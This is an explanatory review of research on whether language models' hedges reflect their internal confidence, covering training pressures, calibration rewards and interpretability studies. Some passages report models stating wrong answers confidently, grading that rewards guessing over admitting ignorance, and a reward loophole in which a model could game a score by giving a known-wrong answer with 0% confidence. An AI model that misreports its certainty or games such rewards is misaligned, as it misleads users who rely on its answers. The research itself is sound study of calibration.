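A model's hedges could still be informative to a reader who had learned how that particular model uses them. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan published a test of this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets.

Liu and Cohan instructed each model to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. Another model picked out the hedges and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". For each hedge that appeared at least ten times, they then calculated the hedging model's average internal confidence, which they call marker internal confidence.

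They summarize the results with seven measures. In the table below, relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so 0 means no variation.

| What the measure compares | Type of figure | Range across 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge's average confidence with confidence in new answers from the same dataset | Average error | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| A hedge's average confidence with confidence in answers from another dataset | Average error | 0.12 to 0.29 |
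| One hedge's average confidence across datasets | Relative spread | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Different hedges' average confidence within a dataset | Relative spread | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| The order of the hedges in two datasets | Correlation | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| A hedge's average confidence with accuracy, across datasets | Correlation | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| A hedge's average confidence with faithfulness, across datasets | Correlation | −0.66 to 0.68 |

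In 12 of the 13 models, the average confidence behind a single hedge varied more between datasets than the averages for different hedges varied within a dataset. A reader could therefore often learn more about a model's confidence from the subject than from the hedge it chose. In a usable dialect, each hedge would reflect the same level of confidence on every subject, and different hedges would reflect clearly different levels.

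Liu and Cohan's figures for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, show what this means in practice. These are its average levels of confidence behind four hedges on four of the datasets:

| Hedge | SimpleQA (hard facts) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SelfAware (some unanswerable questions) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
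| might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model was more confident when it wrote "possibly" on science exams (0.86) than when it wrote "probably" on hard factual questions (0.58). On SelfAware, its confidence was almost the same with either word. Its confidence when it wrote "possibly" ranged from 0.24 to 0.89, so the word can't be translated into a single confidence level.

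The models' rankings of hedges were consistent mostly in separating hedged answers from unhedged ones, and less so in which hedges were stronger. In 11 of the 13 models, Liu and Cohan found an average correlation between rankings of at least 0.68, but they had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the items ranked. When they removed it, the correlation fell in 11 models, and the median across all 13 dropped from 0.77 to 0.39. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model also in the study of accuracy by Liu, Zong and colleagues, the correlation without unhedged answers was 0.18, close to the 0.11 in that study.

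One reason for caution is that if a model is nearly always confident, its average confidence will be high for every hedge, which leaves little room for the averages to differ. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence within each dataset generally ranged from near 0 to near 1, but a few unsure answers are enough to produce that range. The concern applies most to Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose hedges were the steadiest across datasets and among the hardest to tell apart.

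The defence still has some support. Within a single dataset, a hedge's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new answers to within 0.08 to 0.16. A company whose chatbot only answers tax questions could perhaps work out what its hedges mean there. People's hedges also shift with context, and the study didn't compare the models with human speakers. But people who use a general-purpose chatbot often change subject and can't see its average confidence in each one, so hedges whose meaning changes with the subject are of little use to them.

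Larger models don't clearly solve the problem. In the Qwen3 family, the error in applying a hedge's meaning from one dataset to another fell from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.13 in the largest, but the spread between different hedges also shrank, from 0.24 to 0.17. The figures in these studies may not hold for models released since.

### Whether the estimate of confidence is at fault

The results on faithfulness and on private dialects rely on estimates of a model's internal confidence, which researchers infer from how often its repeated answers agree. When a hedge doesn't match the estimate, the estimate could be wrong rather than the hedge.

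Chance probably doesn't explain Liu and Cohan's results. With 20 repeated answers, an estimate of 0.6 for a single claim has a large standard error, about 0.11. But their figures for each hedge are averages over many sentences, about 500 per dataset for GPT-5, so most of that error cancels out. They also checked the model that judged whether answers agreed, and it matched human labels in 98% of cases, though this check doesn't establish that agreement is a good measure of confidence.

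A systematic error is more worrying. Liu and Cohan score whole sentences, including the hedge, which could inflate the confidence behind weak hedges. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B's sentence "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" has an internal confidence of 1.00 despite the hedge. If the model expressed the same doubt in all 20 further answers, they would all agree with the sentence, and the score would reflect steady doubt instead of confidence about the birthplace. Yona and colleagues reduce this risk by first extracting the bare claim from each answer.

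Other ways of estimating confidence might not raise the models' scores. In preliminary tests for *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues found that the alternatives matched the models' wording poorly, so they used agreement among answers. The low scores therefore don't come from choosing an unusually unfavorable estimate, though fitting the wording better doesn't make an estimate more accurate.

Estimates of how certain an answer sounds have errors too. *MetaFaith* tested the scoring setup from Yona and colleagues on 300 rewritten answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of the hedges, compared with 0.67 for an improved version. Small differences between faithfulness scores therefore mean little, especially in Yona and colleagues' 2024 results.

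Several findings don't depend on these details. Liu, Zong and colleagues compared hedges with accuracy rather than internal confidence, and they also found that a hedge's reliability changes from one dataset to another. The models in the 2024 study never hedged unless told to, which is clear even without a fine-grained score. A user who asked such a model the same question twice could get two incompatible answers, both stated as fact, regardless of what the disagreement reveals about the model's confidence.

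### Hesitant phrasing in essays

Most of this research uses short answers to questions. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) instead examined argumentative essays, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All the human essays predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Bakhshi distinguishes "genuine" markers of uncertainty from "performed hesitancy". Genuine markers, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", indicate how strong the evidence is or limit the claim. Performed hesitancy sounds uncertain without doing either. The models' essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice as many as the experts' (0.057) or the non-experts' (0.058). They had 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, between the experts' 0.283 and the non-experts' 0.182.

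To measure how far rhetoric outruns evidence, Bakhshi combines these counts with the number of rhetorical devices, such as lists of three parallel phrases:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed markers) / (genuine markers + 1)

All three counts are per sentence. The models' essays had an average score of 0.017, and the experts' had 0.009. The formula multiplies by the number of performed markers, so doubling that number doubles the score. A difference in that number alone could account for nearly the whole gap.

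The formula also has no term for evidence itself. Bakhshi counted phrases but didn't check whether the claims were true or how confident the models were in them. The study tests none of the three standards, but it shows that counting hesitant phrases is a poor way to judge how carefully a text handles evidence.

The counts are uncertain because a language model annotated the essays, and Bakhshi didn't formally establish how well it agreed with human coders. All the essays were in English. The prompt also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but the instruction could just as well have increased it. It might also explain why 24% of the models' essays left their question open at the end, compared with 3% of the experts'.

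## How training shapes when models hedge

Models seem to learn to answer without hedges mainly in the later stages of training. In tests on models from 2023 and earlier, models trained only to predict text expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the chatbots built from them did the reverse. None of the usual training stages directly rewards hedging on the claims most likely to be wrong.

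### Learning hedges from web text

A model trained to predict text learns which words tend to appear near a hedge, and these associations may have little to do with doubt. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested how OpenAI's GPT-3 completed trivia answers that began with different epistemic markers. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's". They tried 50 such openings on four sets of questions.

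The model was right 47% of the time after markers of uncertainty, such as "maybe it's", and 40% of the time after markers of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's". This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model took confident wording as a sign of knowledge. The worst openings used verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. After "We realize it's", the model got only 14% of capital cities right, though it got every one right after many other openings.

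Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of training text that includes text from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. In the Stack Exchange text, phrases of certainty such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers. Phrases of uncertainty such as "maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 in answers. People asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who can help write "I think this should work for you" to be polite. A model that learned this pattern might follow "maybe it's" with the kind of text found in a helpful answer, and "I'm sure it's" with the kind found in a confused question.

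The use of percentages fits the same explanation. Of 100 uses of "100%" that the researchers read, 44 involved a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. Raising the certainty stated in the prompt from 90% to 100% lowered the probability of the right answer in 21 of 28 comparisons.

The match between accuracy and word counts suggests imitation but doesn't prove it, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on altered text. A direct test would train a model on text with the phrases of certainty moved from questions into answers and nothing else changed, then check whether "I'm sure it's" became the better opening. The counts also come from a collection that the research group EleutherAI released after GPT-3, so they describe text that only resembles what the model learned from. They cover phrases like "I'm sure", but verbs like "realize" caused most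 of the gap in accuracy.

The model also responded at least a little to the markers' meaning. After a marker of uncertainty, it spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer, as expected if it treated "maybe" as a sign of doubt. The accuracy gap was smaller in GPT-4, which got 82% of one set of trivia questions right after hedges and 79% after expressions of certainty, compared with 47% and 39% for GPT-3. All these results concern markers that researchers put in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model chooses its own.

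### What raters reward

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues looked for the stage of training that makes chatbots overconfident. They gave exam questions to nine models from 2023. When they didn't ask the models to say how certain they were, only about 5% of answers contained an epistemic marker. When they asked for markers, step-by-step reasoning or both, 14% of answers expressed doubt and 20% expressed certainty, and 47% of those confident answers were wrong.

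The researchers then compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the instruction-tuned version wrote more markers of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained on human preferences wrote more markers of certainty. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base model and its chat version. These comparisons suggest that preference training caused the reversal, but they don't isolate its effect, because OpenAI may have changed other things between releases and Llama 2's chat version had also gone through instruction tuning.

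Researchers found more direct evidence by testing a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They gave a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, questions about capital cities followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. Correctness can't explain the difference, since the openings contained no answer. But reward models normally score complete answers, and the penalty for doubt might be smaller for those.

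The preference data behind this reward model showed a much weaker tendency. Markers of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred texts with markers of doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with markers of certainty. Raters also preferred plain texts to texts with markers of certainty, so they weren't looking for displays of confidence. The researchers conclude that people are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

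Another explanation is that writers hedge when they are unsure, so the hedged texts may have contained more mistakes, and raters may have rejected them for those mistakes. The counts can't rule this out because they don't compare the same answer with and without a hedge. Either way, a reward model that learns to associate hedges with rejected answers may mark down a hedge even where it is appropriate.

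If such a penalty means that dropping "I think" raises the score of every answer, right or wrong, the model learns to drop it everywhere, even from doubtful claims. The model may still be able to hedge, since prompts such as MetaFaith's restore some hedging. Kaitlyn Zhou and her co-authors suggest adding more epistemic markers to the preference data and training raters to notice their own bias. They are more wary of swapping the raters' choices afterwards, because this could introduce new biases.

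### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading can discourage a model from admitting ignorance even when no rater is biased. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model's best guess at a date has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected scores are:

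guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

"I don't know": 0

On 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements, while one that admits it doesn't know scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the programming test SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

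Predicting text leaves gaps in what models learn, so there will always be some questions they can only guess at. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker. It doesn't show how far training pushes real models towards that strategy, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test this by training models under different grading rules. Grading can also affect hedged answers differently from "I don't know". If a grader checks only the date, "The bridge probably opened in 1932" earns the same mark as "The bridge opened in 1932". Such grading penalizes declining to answer but neither rewards nor penalizes adding "probably", so the raters' preferences may decide whether a model includes the word.

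Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in the prompt. The prompt sets a confidence target *t* and says that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, exceeds the target, *t*, so the model should answer only then. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to say "I don't know". A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points.

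They acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out degrees of uncertainty. One could extend the idea to hedges with a scoring table like this invented one:

| Answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | −4 |
| Hedged | 1 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

At 60% confidence, a plain answer has an expected score of −0.4 points and a hedged one 0.2. Under these rules, the best choice is a plain answer above 75% confidence, a hedged answer between 50% and 75%, and "I don't know" below 50%. The hedge is informative because a correct answer earns one point less when hedged. If a hedged correct answer also earned 2 points, hedging would never score worse than answering plainly, and a model could hedge every answer it gives without lowering its score.

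### Training a model to express its confidence

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, trained a chatbot to change its wording according to a prediction of whether it was right. Their method has four steps:

1. The chatbot drafts an answer to a trivia question.
2. A small separate model reads the chatbot's internal activations and predicts the chance that the draft is right.
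3. A program converts this prediction into a signal for how confident the answer should sound.
4. The chatbot, which the researchers have fine-tuned to follow such signals, writes an answer with matching wording.

This method trains the words a chatbot uses to express confidence. Those words matched the chatbot's accuracy much better than before, but they can only be as good as the separate model's predictions.

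Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They used the model's measured accuracy on each type of problem as the target. If it solved 60% of one type, they trained it to write "60%" after its answers to problems of that type. Despite the title, they mostly trained the model to give numbers, though they also tried a fixed scale of phrases such as "high confidence". The model's stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on kinds of arithmetic that weren't in the training set. However, Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods that work for numbers don't carry over well to verbal markers.

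Both methods need a target for each answer, which is hard to supply for a long text with many claims. Band and colleagues' 2024 method instead rewards a text for how well it helps a reader answer a related question. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to include statements of confidence in its paragraphs, both in words ("I am certain that") and in numbers ("I estimate a 30% chance"). They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a paragraph and another language model, acting as the reader, used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was higher when the reader gave more probability to the right answer.

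With a suitable scoring rule, a model does best when its text leads readers to forecasts that match the real chances. If it makes a doubtful claim sound certain, the reader's forecast is badly wrong whenever the claim is false. If it hedges a well-supported claim, the reader gives the right answer too little probability. Band and colleagues' model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy and about as accurate, and the improvement in calibration extended to scientific questions and biographies.

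The simulated reader may be a weakness. Belem and colleagues found that language models interpret a hedge differently depending on whether the claim is true. If the reader relies on its own knowledge, the writer could be rewarded for a hedge that would mislead a person who doesn't know the answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for poor calibration to ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence *q* as a number. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

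reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model claims 100% confidence, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36, the highest that any stated confidence can give. Without the *y* at the start of the formula, a model could earn the best possible reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Including the *y* makes an honest model's average reward *p*², where *p* is the chance of being right, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher average reward.

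Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training that rewarded only correctness made calibration worse. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that the grading rule matters. But the method trains numerical confidence, and GPT-5's results in Tao and colleagues' tests suggest that hedging words may not improve with it. Developers could train hedging words with the same formula by replacing *q* with the probability that readers infer from the hedge.

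### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and use these documents in training. OpenAI published a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organizes its guidance around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

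Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treated hedging as a default that other considerations could outweigh. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline but puts "Do not lie" at the stronger user level. OpenAI (2025) explained in the October 2025 version that context can override a guideline implicitly, whereas overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction. Someone who had made it clear that they wanted blunt answers could therefore get fewer hedges without asking the model to stop hedging. The same version listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, such as a wrong medication dose.

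Models don't always follow the principles written for them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI's alignment blog reports that newer models are more honest and transparent, and that several later GPT-5 models have overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI expected part of the rise in scores because the Spec had changed since it trained the older models. The overall score combines many rules, so it doesn't measure how often claims marked "probably" are true.

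Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes standards close to two of those used to judge hedges. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to be calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning. It also wants Claude to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, as faithfulness requires. Anthropic considers deliberately vague answers dishonest if they are given to avoid controversy or placate someone, which implies that a hedge can be dishonest even when every statement in it is true.

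### Hedges that inform and hedges that protect

Hedges inform readers when a model uses them more on claims that are likely to be false. If a chatbot ends every answer with "this may not be accurate", the hedge only protects the chatbot from accusations of overclaiming, because readers still don't know which answers to check.

An experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how needless hedges affect users' choices. People played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI called Marvin, choosing each time to rely on its answer or look it up later, and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. In one version, Marvin hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice 66% of the time in the affected rounds and 98% of the time later, when Marvin hedged only wrong answers. In another version, Marvin stated five wrong answers confidently. Compared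 with the first version, players made the right choice more often in the affected rounds (76%) but less often afterwards (86%).

Needless hedging therefore did more harm than overconfidence while it lasted, but the harm was less lasting. The recovery from needless hedging probably depended on the feedback. People using a real chatbot often never learn that a hedged answer was right, so they have less chance to discover that its hedges mean little.

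## Whether hedges report an internal state of the model

A model that has learned to hedge too little may still have information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. When it does write "I'm not sure", is the phrase caused by a state that carries information about its chance of being right? A yes requires three things to be true:

- **The state exists.** Something in the model's activations differs between answers that are likely to be right and answers that are likely to be wrong.
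- **Researchers can read it.** They can recover the information from the activations without waiting for the finished answer.
- **It causes the wording.** The model hedges because it is in that state.

A model's activations could contain good information about its errors that never affects its words. An internal state could also cause hedges without carrying such information, for example if training had taught the model to hedge about medicine however likely its answers were to be correct. That hedging would be a matter of style, and readers couldn't use it to judge which medical answers to doubt.

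### Directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in these lists, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers that accompanies an increase in a property.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. For questions that a model answers with a hedge, the lists average (5, 2), and for questions it answers without one, they average (1, 2). The difference, (4, 0), is the direction for hedging, and it involves only the first number. If a new question produces (4, 3), its first number is closer to 5 than to 1, so we can predict a hedge before the model has written anything. A probe is a formula that makes such predictions from activations.

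Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. For example, if the activations are (4, 3), subtracting 3 from the first number gives (1, 3). If the model then answers without hedging, the change caused it to drop the hedge. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a direction usually involves many of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

A probe can succeed by using information the model never uses. Steering along a direction tests whether that direction affects the output, but doesn't show what it normally represents.

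### A direction for hedged answers

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a hedging direction in small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They told each model to hedge if it was unsure, and used a larger model to score how uncertain each answer sounded. To find the direction, they took the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for the most certain-sounding answers from the average for the least certain-sounding ones.

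Adding this direction made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction derived from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. To check whether the result reflected a quirk of the scoring model, the researchers built a second direction by comparing answers with a list of typical phrases of doubt, and it had a similar effect.

Sounding uncertain is different from being uncertain what to answer. Ji and colleagues measured the latter with semantic entropy. They asked each question ten times, grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated:

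entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each group, for example its share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 2.3 if they all differ. Llama gave ten answers with ten different meanings when asked which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains. Only one of them, "Flight of the Bumblebee", was correct.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between semantic entropy and how uncertain the answers sounded ranged from 0.59 on one set of questions (TriviaQA) to 0.05 on another (PopQA). The PopQA correlation is low partly because of how semantic entropy treats refusals. If a model replies "I don't know" all ten times, it sounds very uncertain but has an entropy of 0, and Llama consistently declined to answer 31% of the PopQA questions. Still, the two measures contained partly different information, since combining them separated wrong answers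 from the rest better than either did alone in eight of nine tests.

Some of this information was available before the answer began. Probes on the last token of the question could predict whether Llama was about to give a wrong answer, with an AUROC of about 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on PopQA, but only 0.57 on Natural Questions (guessing gives 0.5).

The researchers then used the direction to reduce confident errors. When they detected a likely error, they added the direction in proportion to how far the semantic entropy exceeded the uncertainty in the wording. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on the three sets:

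| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong answer that sounds confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answer with a hedge | almost none | 3.4% |
| Refusal to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% |

The steering cut confident errors by nearly a third, and the average reduction across four models was similar. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, but hedged wrong answers rose by only 3.4.

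The direction may have more to do with refusing than with hedging. For these experiments, Ji and colleagues built it from answers that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for uncertainty. Under their scoring instructions, "I don't know" scored 1, but an answer beginning "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scored only 0.4. The answers they used as uncertain examples were therefore probably mostly refusals.

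Random changes of the same size also produced some of the improvement, so not all of it was specific to the hedging direction. On TriviaQA, random changes cut Llama's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the hedging direction cut them to 19.0%. The hedging direction had a much clearer advantage on Natural Questions, where it cut confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random changes cut them only to 35.2%.

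### Confidence stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2026) examines in more detail how a model produces a stated confidence rating. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to rate the chance that the answer was right on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

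The model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could form an estimate while processing the answer and retrieve it later. The order of the text can help distinguish these possibilities because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In this prompt, a line break came between the answer and the request for a rating, so any confidence information at the line break can't be a response to the request.

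Kumaran and colleagues built a steering direction by comparing the 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings to the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were right, so the direction couldn't simply reflect whether an answer was right. Steering at the line break changed the later rating, most strongly in layers 21–25 of the model's 62, but steering one token after the line break had no effect. Steering at the final colon, just before the model gives its rating, worked best in layers 30–35. We would expect this order if the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it later.

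Other interventions support this account:

- When the researchers copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had no comparable effect.
- When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the rating collapsed to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none.
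- In a version with a shorter prompt, they stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break, which changed about 21% of ratings. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

The partial effects suggest that confidence also affects the rating in other ways. The main pattern recurred with other question sets and in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small.

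The stored information is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six such summaries together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. But the extra information doesn't necessarily make the ratings more accurate. The average token probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75.

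The study also illustrates that being able to read information from a model's internal state doesn't show that the state causes the model's output. Probes could recover confidence information from the token after the line break, even though steering there had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues considered whether their steering direction had captured hedging language instead of confidence. If the low-rated answers had contained words like "maybe", the activations after them might have differed for that reason alone. They had GPT-4o mini check the answers, which were mostly a few tokens long, and it found no hedges, so the direction did not come from hedges already in the text.

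That control doesn't show that the same state produces hedges when a model writes without being asked for a rating. In "I think the bridge opened in 1932", the hedge comes before the date, so a state that forms after the answer can't cause it. Such a state could cause the hedge in "1932, I think" or affect a later sentence.

Steering Gemma just before its answer did not change its ratings, whereas Ji and colleagues found their hedging direction at the end of the question, so the two studies may have found different states. Reasoning models could be an exception because they work through a problem before writing the final reply. In Magistral Small, information about the rating built up during the reasoning and peaked at its end, where it could influence the first words of the reply.

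### Kinds of doubt and a broader signal

People hedge for different reasons, such as an ambiguous question or sources that disagree. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) searched three reasoning models for separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

They built the directions from words of doubt and certainty. For each word, they estimated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to write it, either immediately or later. Then, for each kind of uncertainty, they subtracted the average change for certainty words from the average change for doubt words. This did not require knowing which answers were right.

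Although these directions were made from vocabulary, they also predicted errors. Measured at the end of the model's reasoning, they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 among answers of similar length. Adding the average uncertainty in the model's token probabilities raised this to between 0.68 and 0.71. Controlling for length matters because wrong answers tend to be longer. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.69 without the control and 0.52 with it.

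Words of doubt are linked to actual errors, which is some evidence that hedges are not purely stylistic. The evidence for four distinct kinds of doubt is more suggestive. When Braun and colleagues used prompts that created each kind of uncertainty without naming it, the resulting activations favoured fitting words, such as "controversial" for conflicting evidence. The researchers also tracked a model's answer about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia. The reading indicated missing information while the model explained that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, but ended by indicating general uncertainty on the word "her", for no obvious reason.

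Some of these directions may reflect a broader signal. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a state that tracks whether a model's current approach is likely to succeed. They used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives a score of +1 or −1. For paragraphs written after the player had worked out the rule, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the point where the text satisfied it.

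The resulting direction, called the value axis, also worked outside the game. When the model was asked whether its answer to a competition mathematics problem was correct, the activations just before its reply predicted whether it would usually say yes. Steering towards high value made it say yes more often. When the question was whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same steering made it say yes less often, so the steering wasn't simply making the word "yes" more likely.

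Jiang and colleagues suggest that the directions in the studies by Ji and Kumaran could be components of this more general one. They didn't test this directly, and they worked mainly with one small model. The general direction was also built from a guessing game, so it may include features of the game.

Their results also show how such a signal can stop being informative. They trained models to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", which raised the share of trials in which that word had the highest value from 21% to 36%. When the researchers told these models to use the word in variable names, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they had when steered towards high value, even though the name doesn't make code more likely to work. Preference training may therefore change the state behind a model's confidence as well as the words it uses to express it.

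### Choosing a word that fits the evidence

Even a model with a good internal estimate has to choose words that express it. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this with short stories that supplied all the evidence. In one example, a toy is in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out the red and green boxes, the toy "has to" be in the blue one, but if it rules out only the red box, the toy "may" be in the blue one.

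Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Four models about ten times larger did so 80% to 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2 7B got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have chosen the same expression in both versions nearly every time.

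Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Ji and colleagues found a hedging direction, scored 55%. A small model can evidently have a direction that makes it sound less certain without reliably matching "may" and "has to" to the evidence. Some mismatches between hedges and internal confidence could arise when the model chooses its words, as they seemed to when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models the probabilities and asked for a phrase. The test on which Llama scored 55% used older models and asked them to choose between two expressions, so it provides little evidence about how newer models hedge in their own sentences.

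### From steering to a genuine report

The steering results invite an argument that hedges are genuine reports of an internal state. It has four premises:

1. *Some feature of the activations goes with doubt.* All four studies of activations found one.
2. *The feature carries information about whether the answer is right.* The evidence is moderate. Most of the AUROC figures fall between 0.65 and 0.75, which is better than guessing but leaves many errors undetected.
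3. *Changing the feature changes the wording.* This is well supported for confidence ratings and for short answers to trivia questions.
4. *The feature also produces the wording when nobody intervenes.* For ratings, the swaps and restored activations in Gemma support this. For spontaneous hedges, there is little direct evidence.

The conclusion follows only if a single feature satisfies all four premises, but so far the evidence for the premises comes from different features in different models.

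Steering alone can't establish the last premise. Pushing a fuel gauge's needle to "empty" doesn't prove that the needle is connected to the tank. Similarly, steering could make a model write "I'm not sure" without changing its estimate of the answer.

The hedging direction in Ji and colleagues' study might control only a style of hedging or refusing. Their method relies on a mismatch between the model's wording and its semantic entropy, and the researchers linked the two themselves by using the entropy to set the steering strength. The steered model stated fewer errors confidently, but a direction that controlled only style would have the same effect.

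Style is a less likely explanation of the ratings in Gemma. Scrambling the answer lowered the rating, and restoring the line break partly reversed this, so information about the answer reaches the rating through the stored state. But Kumaran and colleagues didn't test the effect of telling the model to respond "uncertainly", which they note might change the stored confidence or only the final step of putting it into words.

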